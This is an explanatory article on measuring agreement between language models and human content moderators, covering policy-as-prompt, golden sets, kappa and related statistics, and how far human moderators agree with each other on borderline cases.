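# How Often Language Models Agree with Trained Content Moderators on Borderline Cases

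## How policies, human reviewers and language models produce moderation labels

Content moderation is deciding which posts, comments, images and videos from users an online service will carry. A content policy is the set of written rules behind those decisions. Examples include Meta's Community Standards, which cover Facebook and Instagram, and the rules of a single discussion forum. Whoever applies the policy to a piece of content gives it a label, in the simplest case "violates" or "does not violate". The service then removes the content, restricts it or leaves it alone.

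For years, human moderators shared this work with machine-learning programs trained on past human decisions. Platforms now also use large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind products such as ChatGPT, which can take the written policy as part of their input. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, language models have already taken over roughly half of Meta's human review requests, and the company wants that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company tests any AI system against the decisions of its most experienced reviewers before the system makes real enforcement decisions.

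### From a reported comment to a decision

According to Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018), software routes a comment reported as hate speech by language or type of violation to the queue of a reviewer trained in the relevant part of the policy. Reviewers can judge some items at a glance, such as an image containing adult nudity, an example from Meta's *How review teams work*. A comment containing a slur can take longer, because people may use the same word to attack others or to empower themselves. Meta sometimes gives reviewers extra information about such words, and a reviewer who needs help can escalate the comment to subject specialists or the content policy team.

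A trained moderator is someone who has been trained on a policy and applies it as a job. Meta's *How review teams are trained* describes at least 80 hours with a live instructor, followed by practice on a replica of the review system and a report on where the trainee applies the policies accurately and where they need more practice. On the job, reviewers can search the Community Standards and the training materials, and a tool highlights slurs according to region. Many moderators work for contractors. Meta counted over 15,000 reviewers at partner companies in January 2022, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of these companies. Meta (2026) plans to rely less on these vendors as newer AI systems take over repetitive reviews, while people continue to make the highest-risk decisions.

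Meta regularly audits a sample of its reviewers' decisions because, as its *Helping reviewers make the right calls* explains, two reviewers can judge the same post differently where the policy is not prescriptive enough. Microsoft's *Reviewer training* describes similar periodic checks.

Changes in reviewer training and procedure can alter moderation labels even when the content does not change. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09–0.11%, up from 0.06–0.07%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and revised review workflows, which had changed how people labelled the samples behind the estimate. The reference label, which is the human decision against which researchers compare a model's label, therefore depends on the reviewer's training and workflow as well as on the comment.

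If Meta removes the comment, the person who posted it can ask for another review. If they still disagree, they can appeal to the Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta set up to review its content decisions. Users have been able to appeal removals to the Board since October 2020, and *Users Can Now Appeal Content Left Up on Facebook or Instagram* (Rosen, 2021) announced that they could also appeal Facebook's decisions to leave up other people's content. The Board chooses which cases it hears. It checks Meta's decision against the company's policies, values and human rights commitments, and its rulings bind Meta, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*.

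A comment can therefore receive one label from the first reviewer, another from an auditor, a third on re-review and, rarely, a fourth from the Board, and these labels may differ. Anyone who reports that a model "agrees with human moderators" has chosen one of these labels as the reference.

### Who labels, and what they can see

Most online communities have no moderation system like Meta's. On Reddit, a site made up of thousands of separate forums, volunteer moderators make the vast majority of content decisions, according to *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreements among them. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) stress in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that such volunteers write their own guidelines, argue about them, and know the community they are judging. One example is ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to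 change their minds. Its public moderation standards, described in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), allow a moderator to remove a comment for being rude or for failing to challenge the original post. To apply the second rule, the moderator has to read the original post as well as the comment. The moderator usually replies to the removed comment and explains how to appeal. *AppealMod* (2023) reports that appeals against bans on Reddit go back to the forum's own moderators, who prefer to review them by hand.

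Much of the academic evidence comes from crowd workers rather than trained moderators. Crowd workers label items for small payments through an online marketplace, usually from short instructions and often seeing only the isolated text. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, a study at Google, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) note that the few public datasets of harmful content often rely on these workers, whose labels contain significant disagreement. They used the decisions of Google's own trained moderators instead.

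Researchers sometimes label content themselves, but missing context can make this difficult. When the Google team checked its data, two researchers independently labelled 500 comments using the public policy text, and a third helped settle disagreements. They could also answer "missing context", because they saw only the comment, whereas the trained moderators had been able to see the page it appeared on and the rest of the conversation. Among the comments that the moderators had passed as harmless, the researchers agreed on 77%, saw a possible violation in 8% and could not decide on 15%. One comment they could not decide on was "Shoot that dirtbag horse!", which could be a threat or a remark about a video game.

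The language models in that study also received only the text of the comment. When a model disagreed with a moderator, it may have misapplied the policy, or it may have lacked the conversation that made the answer obvious to the moderator. An agreement figure does not distinguish between these causes. Researchers can change the test to give models more context. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a sample prompt with space for the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts.

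### Putting the policy in the prompt

The older kind of automated moderation uses a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories its developers fixed when they trained it. The moderation service in OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* checks whether a text is sexual, hateful or violent, or promotes self-harm. Those categories would not help a forum ban spoilers. To build a classifier, engineers collect labelled examples and adjust the program until its output matches the labels. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes how this process continues once the technology is in use. Reviewers make the final decision when the technology has low confidence, and its accuracy improves after thousands of their decisions.

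*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) points out that a classifier trained on labelled examples is never given the policy itself. It learns what the examples labelled "unsafe" have in common, so engineers have to retrain it if the policy changes. The old labels may no longer fit the new rules, and *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) observes that relabelling old data is often impractical.

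A language model can work from the rules directly. Its prompt, the text it receives as input, contains an instruction *I*, the policy *P* and the content *C*. The model uses these to assign a probability to each label *y*, written p(*y* | *I*, *P*, *C*). A classifier computes only p(*y* | *C*), and the policy is implicit in its internal settings. In one of the Google prompts, *P* was a numbered list of eight rules on election and census misinformation. The list was followed by a question about whether the comment below violated the policy, and then by the comment itself. The model answered yes or no. A platform can add a rule by editing the prompt. Palla and colleagues at Spotify call this "policy-as-prompt".

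Some models that apply written policies have also been trained on human judgments. OpenAI trained an internal forerunner of gpt-oss-safeguard, its downloadable model for applying custom policies, partly by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. Meta's moderation models have also been trained on reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder. When such a model agrees with moderators, the agreement may come partly from this training rather than from the policy in the prompt. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

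The wording of a policy also affects the labels a model produces. Palla and colleagues worked with moderators at a music platform to label 2,115 requests for playlists, then had GPT-4o-mini sort requests into six categories under several phrasings of the same policy. A version with altered punctuation and a version with tighter prose had nearly identical average accuracy, 78.90% and 78.97%, but produced different labels for some of the same requests. A comparison that reports only average accuracy will miss these differences, which can change the outcome for individual users.

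A zero-shot prompt contains the policy but no decided cases. A few-shot prompt adds a handful of policy examples, which are pieces of content shown with the decision reached on each. Thomas and colleagues used five comments in their few-shot prompts, three that violated the policy in question and two that violated no policy, each with the human verdict attached. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy prompt with four sections (instructions, definitions, criteria, examples) and four to six short examples near the line between allowed and forbidden content. A platform can use the same examples in every prompt or have software look up similar past cases for each new comment.

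### Golden sets and the policy-revision loop

Testing a prompt involves comparing the model's labels with a golden set, a small collection of cases that policy experts have labelled for this purpose. Platforms can also use golden sets to test human moderators. In one strict test of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model's labels matched the golden set under every policy.

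OpenAI gave golden sets a second use in August 2023. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), by Lilian Weng, Vik Goel and Andrea Vallone, sets out a procedure for improving the policy itself:

1. Policy experts write a policy, choose a small number of examples and label them according to it.
2. GPT-4 receives the policy and labels the same examples without access to the experts' answers.
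3. The experts study the mismatches. They can ask GPT-4 for the reasoning behind a label, look for ambiguity in the policy's definitions, and rewrite the policy to clear it up.
4. GPT-4 labels the set again under the new text, and the experts repeat the cycle until they are satisfied with the policy.

OpenAI said this cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours. The platform can then label content at scale with GPT-4, or use GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller, cheaper model.

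Revising a policy after GPT-4 disagrees with the experts seems sensible, but it makes the agreement rate harder to interpret. Suppose a forum bans "insulting other users", and the golden set includes the comment "Only an idiot would believe that." The experts label it as allowed because it is aimed at nobody in particular, but GPT-4 labels it as a violation. The experts add a sentence saying that remarks without a specific target do not count, and on the next round GPT-4 agrees with them. If every moderator on the forum already applied the rule that way, the new sentence only writes down the existing practice. If the moderators had been split, the experts have made a new rule, and a borderline comment has become an easy one. Agreement rises in both cases, but in the second, part of the rise comes from changing the policy, and any decisions that moderators made before the change were made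 under a different rule.

The golden set also stops being a fair test once the experts have used it to rewrite the policy. If the model's labels differ from the experts' on ten of 100 comments, the experts can write a clarification for each of the ten and bring agreement on the set to 100%. The model might still get ten of 100 new comments wrong if each clarification covers little beyond the comment that prompted it. A fair test needs cases that nobody consulted during the rewriting, labeled by people who apply the final policy and have not seen the model's answers. In 2023, OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 was as accurate as lightly trained moderators but less accurate than well-trained ones, as The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* reported. Thomas and colleagues complain that OpenAI gave no experimental details, so outsiders cannot tell how fair the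 comparison was.

If the loop runs for long, Palla and colleagues worry that experts will come to favour rules that a model handles well over rules that leave room for context. Neumann and colleagues expect volunteer communities to be similarly tempted to reword their guidelines to prevent a model's mistakes. A platform could reach very high agreement this way with a policy that serves its users worse.

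Much of the difficulty will come from borderline cases, where competent people applying the same policy may reach different decisions. *The Gray Area* finds that moderators disagree on about one in seven Reddit cases. Critics also expect automated moderation to fail on borderline cases. The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, write in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. Meta employees quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* say much the same about nuance. A high overall agreement rate does little to answer these critics, because clear cases can account for most of the agreement. The remaining questions are how far agreement between models and trained moderators falls on borderline cases, and whether showing the model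 examples of decided cases raises it again.

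## What the agreement statistics measure

Suppose a moderator and a model each label the same 1,000 posts. The moderator finds 27 violations. The model flags 33 posts, and 18 of them are among the moderator's 27. These counts reproduce the scores of one Google model on random posts from the social network Bluesky, which Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, although there the researchers supplied the human labels themselves. Every statistic in common use comes from the same four counts:

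| | Moderator: violation | Moderator: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: violation** | 18 | 15 | 33 |
| **Model: no violation** | 9 | 958 | 967 |
| **Total** | 27 | 973 | 1,000 |

### Percent agreement, precision, recall and F1

Percent agreement is the share of posts that the model and the moderator label the same way, here (18 + 958) / 1,000 = 97.6%. A model's "accuracy" against human labels is the same statistic. The result is only 0.3 percentage points higher than the 97.3% a model would get by never flagging anything, because the moderator passed 973 of the posts.

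Precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations, 18 of 33 or 55%. Recall is the share of violations that the model flags, 18 of 27 or 67%. Some papers add specificity, the share of permitted posts that the model leaves alone, which is 958 of 973 or 98.5%. All three are calculated as if the moderator's label were correct, so a model's precision goes down when it flags a real violation that the moderator missed. Thomas and colleagues estimated that if their second review of the comments was more accurate than the moderators' decisions, even a perfect model could reach only 92% precision against those decisions.

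F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). In counts, it is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from the model and the moderator: 2 × 18 / (33 + 27) = 0.60. Unlike precision and recall, F1 does not depend on whose decisions are treated as correct. If the model and the moderator swap roles, precision and recall switch values, but F1 stays at 0.60. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) point out in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, that F1 equals the "positive agreement" between two observers.

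The same calculation for the label "no violation" gives 0.99. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, here 0.79. Percent agreement also averages the two scores, but weights each by its category's share of all labels. Violations make up only 3% of the labels, so their F1 score of 0.60 hardly affects percent agreement.

F1 leaves out the posts that both labellers passed, so it tends to be high where violations are common. The same Google model scored an F1 of 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, 83.7% of which were violations. A program that flagged every post in that set would have scored 0.91.

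### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Two labellers who guess will still agree some of the time, and they will agree very often if both nearly always guess "no violation". Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond this chance level, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond it:

κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *a* is the observed agreement, and *e* is the agreement expected if the model and the moderator kept their own flagging rates but made their decisions independently. If the model flags a share *m* of posts and the moderator a share *h*, then *e* = *mh* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *h*).

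In the example *m* is 0.033 and *h* is 0.027. The chance of both flagging a post is 0.033 × 0.027 = 0.0009, and the chance of both passing it is 0.967 × 0.973 = 0.9409, so *e* is 0.9418. Kappa is then (0.976 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about 0.59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Vanbelle and colleagues suggest interpreting kappa through disagreement, which is often easier. The model and the moderator disagree on 2.4% of posts, and by chance they would disagree on 5.8%. The observed disagreement is about 41% of the disagreement expected by chance, so kappa is about 1 − 0.41, or 0.59.

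Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but alpha calculates expected disagreement from everyone's pooled labels, with a small correction for sample size. Alpha suits studies with more than two labellers, or where different moderators label different posts. In the example, alpha is also 0.59. The two statistics differ more when one labeller flags much more than the other, because kappa uses each labeller's own flagging rate while alpha uses the pooled rate.

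Critics have faulted kappa for decades, mostly because it can be low when agreement is high. Gwet (2008) gives an example in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* in which two raters sort 125 people into two categories. The raters agree on 94.4% of them, yet Scott's pi, a statistic closely related to kappa, is −0.03. Gwet regards this as a paradox and attributes it to the way these statistics estimate chance agreement.

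Gwet's alternative, AC1, starts from a different idea of chance. Labellers know the answer for some items and toss a fair coin for the rest. Agreement by chance requires at least one of them to be guessing, and in that case they agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often labellers guess, so Gwet approximates it by 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average of the two flagging rates. Half of this is the chance term *g*:

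AC1 = (*a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*), where *g* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

In the example, *q* is 0.03, so *g* is 0.0582 and AC1 is (0.976 − 0.0582) / 0.9418, or about 0.97. The previous statistic gave 0.59 for the same four counts.

Vach and Gerke (2023) explain the gap in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. Gwet's *g* is the probability that two independent labellers with the same flagging rate would *disagree*, so AC1 is a comparison of observed agreement with expected disagreement. As violations become rarer, expected agreement rises and expected disagreement falls. If percent agreement stays fixed, kappa therefore goes down and AC1 goes up. AC1 can even approach 1 when the two sets of labels have no relation to each other. The model that never flags anything shows how far this can go:

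| Statistic | Takes the human as correct? | Model in the example | Model that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | No | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| Precision | Yes | 55% | undefined |
| Recall | Yes | 67% | 0% |
| F1 for violations | No | 0.60 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | No | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Cohen's kappa | No | 0.59 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | No | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| Gwet's AC1 | No | 0.97 | 0.97 |

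For content moderation, Vach and Gerke's argument seems stronger. In Gwet's own example, one rater put two people in the rarer category and the other put five different people there. If that category were "violates the policy", the raters would not have agreed on any violation, and a score near zero would be fair. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could have a separate use, with its own scale for interpreting it.

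The choice matters because Majumdar and colleagues use AC1 to compare models with each other. Between gemma4 and qwen3.5, AC1 is 0.78 on the already moderated posts and higher on the other sets. On the random posts, the two models' precision and recall imply that each flagged only about 4% of posts, so AC1 would have been about 0.91 even if they had never flagged the same post.

### Balanced test sets and live traffic

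Many test sets contain a far higher share of violations than a platform's ordinary traffic. Thomas and colleagues tested models on equal numbers of violating and permitted comments, and their best setup for hate speech agreed with Google's moderators 91.1% of the time, well below the 97.6% in the Bluesky example. But if the moderators' labels split evenly, chance agreement is 50% no matter how often the model flags comments, so kappa is (0.911 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.82.

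The balanced set has the lower percentage agreement but the higher kappa because chance would produce much more disagreement there. The model and the moderators disagreed on 8.9% of comments in that set, less than a fifth of the 50% expected by chance. In the Bluesky example, the 2.4% disagreement is about two fifths of the 5.8% expected by chance.

The hate speech model's kappa of 0.82 would be lower on a live platform. The model had a recall of 94.8% and a specificity of 87.3%. At those rates, if 27 of 1,000 posts were violations, it would catch about 26 of them but also flag about 124 of the 973 permitted posts.

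| | Half the items violate | 2.7% of the items violate |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Specificity | 87% | 87% |
| Percent agreement | 91% | 87.5% |
| Precision | 88% | 17% |
| F1 for violations | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.82 | 0.26 |

The model makes errors at the same rates in both columns, and only the mix of posts differs. Gwet proves more generally that if labellers are equally accurate on both categories and their error rates stay fixed, kappa approaches zero as one category disappears.

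The right-hand column probably understates this model's performance. Many of the permitted comments in the Google data were offensive or inflammatory without breaking the rules, while ordinary traffic is mostly harmless chat that a model would rarely flag. Readers therefore cannot convert a balanced score into a live one by arithmetic alone, because the permitted posts differ in difficulty as well as in number. Scores from the two kinds of test should not go in the same ranking. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend that researchers publish each labeller's share of positive results next to kappa. In moderation this share is the flagging rate, and kappa is hard to interpret without it.

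### Is a kappa of 0.61 "substantial"?

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, using a scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Values below 0 are "poor", 0–0.20 "slight", 0.21–0.40 "fair", 0.41–0.60 "moderate", 0.61–0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as useful benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis.

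Vanbelle and colleagues advise against the scale. The level of agreement needed depends on how people will use the labels, and a level that is fine for a recreational heart-rate monitor may be too low for a hospital. Researchers also apply the scale's terms to statistics other than kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports one pair of clinicians whose diagnoses had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). In the Bluesky example, agreement on the same labels would be "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

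Verbal labels such as "substantial" also don't show statistical uncertainty, another of Vanbelle and colleagues' objections. The kappa of 0.59 is based on only 27 violations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.74, well into the "substantial" range.

Others object that the labels are too generous. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* reports that McHugh considers "substantial" misleading for a kappa of 0.61 in a clinical laboratory and would call anything from 0.60 to 0.79 "moderate". The argument, as summarised there, treats 0.61 as 61% agreement with a 40% error rate. This is a mistake, since a kappa near 0.6 can occur with 97.6% agreement. The worry is still reasonable, because a reader who sees "substantial" may not ask how many violations the model missed.

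The main defence of these labels is that people have to decide somehow whether agreement is good enough. Landis and Koch wanted a consistent vocabulary, and Gwet argues in a handbook on the AgreeStat site that experience within a discipline generally supplies the thresholds. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* concedes that the categories are arbitrary but uses them because orthopaedic researchers recognise them. *Which value aspects are relevant for the evaluation of medical devices?* adopts a compromise from Gwet, which keeps the labels but assigns the level that the data support with 95% confidence. This may be lower than the level the score itself falls in.

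This defence works best in a field where studies resemble each other. Surgeons who classify the same kind of fracture in similar patients can learn from experience what a kappa of 0.6 usually means. Moderation studies vary widely in the proportion of posts that are violations. With the same error rates, the hate speech model above would have its agreement rated "almost perfect" on the balanced set and "fair" on the set where violations are rare. Allowing for statistical uncertainty does not solve this problem. A more useful benchmark would be the kappa between two trained moderators on the same posts.

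### Comparing two prompts on the same posts

A platform that adds examples to a prompt will want to know whether the new prompt is better than the old one. If it tries both on the same posts, it can use McNemar's test, which depends only on the posts where one prompt matched the reference label and the other did not. Here is an invented result for 1,000 posts:

| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
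|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt right** | 880 | 20 broken |
| **Old prompt wrong** | 40 fixed | 60 |

The old prompt is right on 900 posts and the new one on 920. The 940 posts on which the prompts do equally well or badly tell us nothing about which is better. If the prompts were equally good, each of the other 60 posts would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. With *f* posts fixed and *b* broken, the test statistic is

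χ² = (*f* − *b*)² / (*f* + *b*)

which is 20² / 60, or 6.7. A value above 3.84 would arise by luck less than 5% of the time, and 6.7 would arise about 1% of the time. The evidence for the new prompt is fairly good.

Suppose the new prompt had instead corrected the decisions on 90 posts and introduced errors on 70. Accuracy would again rise from 90% to 92%, but the statistic would be 20² / 160, or 2.5, and chance alone would produce a larger value about 11% of the time. The new prompt would also have changed the outcome for 160 posts instead of 60, which may matter to the people who wrote them.

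Tables of results usually omit how many comments a change of prompt fixed and how many it broke. In Thomas and colleagues' hate speech tests, two altered prompts each raised the larger model's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points over the same starting prompt, but McNemar's test gave a *p*-value of 0.090 for one and 0.026 for the other. The *p*-values could differ because of rounding in the accuracy figures or because the two prompts fixed and broke different numbers of comments. Readers would need those counts to tell which.

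A small improvement can also have a low *p*-value. Those tests used 20,000 comments per policy, so an improvement of 0.2 points is a net gain of about 40 comments. The test does not show which kind of post improved. All 40 fixed posts in the table could be easy ones that the old prompt got wrong. To find out whether a prompt helps on borderline cases, researchers have to identify those cases beforehand and count fixes and breaks among them separately.

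### How an average hides borderline cases

Overall agreement is a weighted average of agreement on clear cases and agreement on borderline ones. If borderline cases are a share *s* of the total, then

overall agreement = (1 − *s*) × agreement on clear cases + *s* × agreement on borderline cases

The published average agreement across all posts does not show how often a model agrees with moderators on borderline ones. If 100 of 1,000 posts are borderline, a model that matches the moderators on all 900 clear posts and 50 of the borderline ones has an overall agreement of 95%. With two possible labels, random guessing would also be expected to match 50 of the borderline posts. A model that matches the moderators on all 100 borderline posts and 850 of the clear ones has the same overall agreement of 95%.

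An overall kappa can also hide poor agreement on borderline posts. If the moderators' labels split evenly both among the borderline posts and among the rest, the first model's kappa is 0.90 overall, which is "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale, but 0 on the borderline posts.

Real models make errors that cluster in this way. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compare language models with crowd workers on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless comments that did not contain the word "you", and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. Because replies address other people more often, Haiku's labels made conversations appear to grow more toxic as they went deeper, while the crowd workers' labels showed a slight decline. Yue and Vance also prove that a model with a kappa of 0.9 could still get the direction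 of this trend wrong. Average agreement can likewise hide errors concentrated in borderline cases, although these are not the same as comments with many second-person words.

Small changes in the average are also ambiguous. In a set of 1,000 posts, overall agreement rises by one point if agreement on the 100 borderline posts rises from 50% to 60%, or if the model corrects ten mistakes on clear posts. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to publish the borderline results separately, along with the number of borderline posts and the test used to identify them. With only 100 such posts, an agreement rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The reference labels are also least certain on these posts.

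## How far human moderators agree with each other

A model's agreement rate is hard to judge without knowing how often two trained moderators would agree on the same posts. According to *Venire* (2024), which describes a system for referring difficult Reddit comments to panels of moderators, only two earlier studies had directly tested how often moderators disagree. Both used comments from large Reddit forums, where the moderators are volunteers. There is even less evidence for trained moderators, and much of it comes from tasks other than ordinary rule enforcement.

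### Trained moderators

The closest to a direct test comes from Wykop.pl, a Polish site for sharing and discussing links, which recruits moderators from its users and trains them. For *BAN-PL* (2023), three of these moderators labelled tweets from a Polish test set as offensive or not. Their agreement averaged 0.59 on two versions of kappa for more than two labellers. They called about 40% of the tweets offensive, so this kappa means that any two of them agreed, on average, on roughly 80% of the tweets. They might agree more often in their usual work, where they can see a post's context and know the site.

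Four moderators at the Dutch news forum NUjij reached a similar score, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62, in *Hybrid moderation in the newsroom* (2023). But they were choosing good comments to feature under an article, which is partly a matter of taste, and the figure comes from comments on only five articles.

In *Do your content moderators agree on their decisions?*, Virpioja examined two weeks of decisions by eight working moderators. Virpioja works for Utopia Analytics, a company that sells automated moderation. The most lenient moderator rejected 12.8% of messages and the strictest 39.2%. These two mostly worked separate shifts and saw different messages, but if they had judged the same messages and kept those rejection rates, they would have disagreed on at least 26.4% of them, with a kappa of at most 0.37. The company's model predicted slightly fewer violations in the stricter moderator's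 messages, which suggests that the gap did not arise because that moderator saw more violations. However, the model had learned from the same moderators' decisions, so it is not an independent check.

The lowest agreement, a kappa of 0.055, comes from *PerspectiveMod* (Vecchi, Falk and colleagues, 2025), in which five experts judged whether each of 225 comments needed a moderator to step in. That is barely better than chance. The experts came from a civic platform, the moderation team of ChangeMyView and academic research. Stepping in could mean keeping a discussion on topic or helping someone clarify an argument, so an expert could want to intervene in a comment that broke no rule. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well moderators agree on removals.

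Interviews suggest some reasons why moderators disagree, but they don't produce an agreement rate. In *Navigating the gray areas of content moderation*, Stockinger, Schäfer and Lecheler (2025) asked 18 professional moderators which uncivil comments they would act on, and compared the answers across organisations, platforms and individuals. According to Palloks's summary of the project, the moderators worked for news organisations or political parties in Austria and Germany. Moderators with different employers may decide differently because they apply different policies. A fair test of agreement therefore has to have all moderators apply the same policy, and of the studies above, only the Wykop study comes close to this for rule-breaking content.

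### What platforms publish

No large platform appears to publish how often two of its own reviewers agree on the same post, though platforms have ways to measure this. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from a professional association for trust and safety workers, describes two common audits. In one, a second reviewer checks a sample of past decisions. In the other, the platform tests reviewers by adding cases with known answers, called a golden set, to their ordinary queue.

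Facebook has gone further, using a separate panel of three reviewers to check its front-line moderators' decisions, according to *Content Moderation by LLM* (Huang, 2024). *QUEST* (2021) describes an internal Facebook system called CLARA, which uses reviewers' decisions to estimate each reviewer's confusion matrix, a table of right and wrong decisions for each label. Facebook has therefore been able to estimate its reviewers' error rates for years. Microsoft's page about reviewer training doesn't include results from the company's periodic checks.

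The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission, but it does not require them to report how often human reviewers agree with each other. TikTok (2025) announced an accuracy of 99.2% for its moderation systems in the first half of that year. A figure like this measures how often decisions match some reference, and two moderators judging the same video might still disagree much more than 0.8% of the time.

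Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* explains that the reports must also state how many internal appeals led to the original decision being upheld or reversed. Reversals are the closest public substitute for an agreement rate, but a poor one. TSPA warns that appealed decisions often differ from decisions in general. The person reviewing an appeal may also know what the first reviewer decided, whereas reviewers in a proper agreement study decide independently.

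### Crowd workers and research annotators

Studies of other labellers are much more common. In *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (2017), five annotators each accepted or rejected comments from Gazzetta, a Greek sports news site. Pairs of annotators agreed on 81% of comments on average, with a mean kappa of 0.47. The researchers collected new labels because the site's past moderation decisions did not all follow one standard. Gazzetta sometimes told its moderators to be stricter, for example during violent events.

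A written policy seems to help annotators agree. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) had annotators judge Arabic Facebook posts twice, once by Facebook's written standards and once by personal opinion. Their kappa was 0.52 with the standards and 0.37 without. The type of content matters too. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral with a kappa of 0.50. Raw agreement was above 97% for both adult content and scams, but kappa was 0.71 for adult content and only 0.25 for scams, which were both rare and hard to label consistently.

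The low end of the range comes from posts chosen for their difficulty. Majumdar and colleagues showed annotators the Bluesky posts on which two models had reached opposite decisions, along with each model's reasons. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.27 on which decision was right and 0.25 on which model had cited the better part of the policy.

| Study | Who judged what | Kappa or alpha |
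|---|---|---|
| *Hybrid moderation in the newsroom* | Trained moderators: comments worth featuring | 0.62 |
| *BAN-PL* | Trained moderators: offensive tweets | 0.59 |
| Vecchi and colleagues | Moderators and academics: need for intervention | 0.06 |
| Vecchi and colleagues | Crowd workers: need for intervention | −0.10 to 0.22 |
| *Who Should Set the Standards?* | Annotators: violations of Facebook's standards | 0.52 |
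| *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* | Annotators: hateful, offensive or neutral tweets | 0.50 |
| *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* | Annotators: news comments to reject | 0.47 |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Annotators: posts on which two models disagree | 0.27 |

Kappa is about 0.6 for people with training and about 0.5 for people without it, but the tasks and the shares of violating posts differ too much to attribute the gap to training. In the one study that gave both groups the same question, experts and crowd workers did about equally badly.

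### The limit that human disagreement sets

When moderators disagree with each other, no model can agree with all of them. To see how much this costs a good model, suppose that a panel of experts settles the right label for each post, and that a single expert matches the panel's verdict with probability *p*. Two experts agree when both match the verdict, which has probability *p*², or when both miss it, which has probability (1 − *p*)². With only two possible labels, two people who both miss must have given the same wrong label. So

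agreement between two experts = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

A model that always gives the panel's verdict agrees with an expert whenever that expert does too, with probability *p*.

| *p* | Two experts agree | Perfect model agrees with one expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90.5% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 60% |

A model therefore doesn't have to be exceptional to agree with moderators more often than they agree with each other. At *p* = 0.9, a model that errs as often as a single expert would match another expert's labels 82% of the time, and a perfect model would match them 90% of the time.

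Solving the formula for *p* gives *p* = (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2, where *A* is the share of posts on which two experts agree. The Gazzetta annotators' 81% agreement gives a *p* of about 0.90, so even a perfect model would appear to be wrong on about a tenth of the comments when tested against one annotator.

All this assumes that every expert has the same *p* on every post, whichever label is right, but real queues mix easy and hard posts. Suppose *p* is 0.98 on 900 clear posts and 0.6 on 100 borderline ones. Two experts would agree on 91.7% of the whole set, and a perfect model would score 94.2%, but applying the backwards formula to 91.7% would give 95.6% for that model. On the borderline posts alone, a perfect model would score 60% and a model no better than one expert would score 52%. A test with only 100 such posts would be too small to distinguish the two models reliably.

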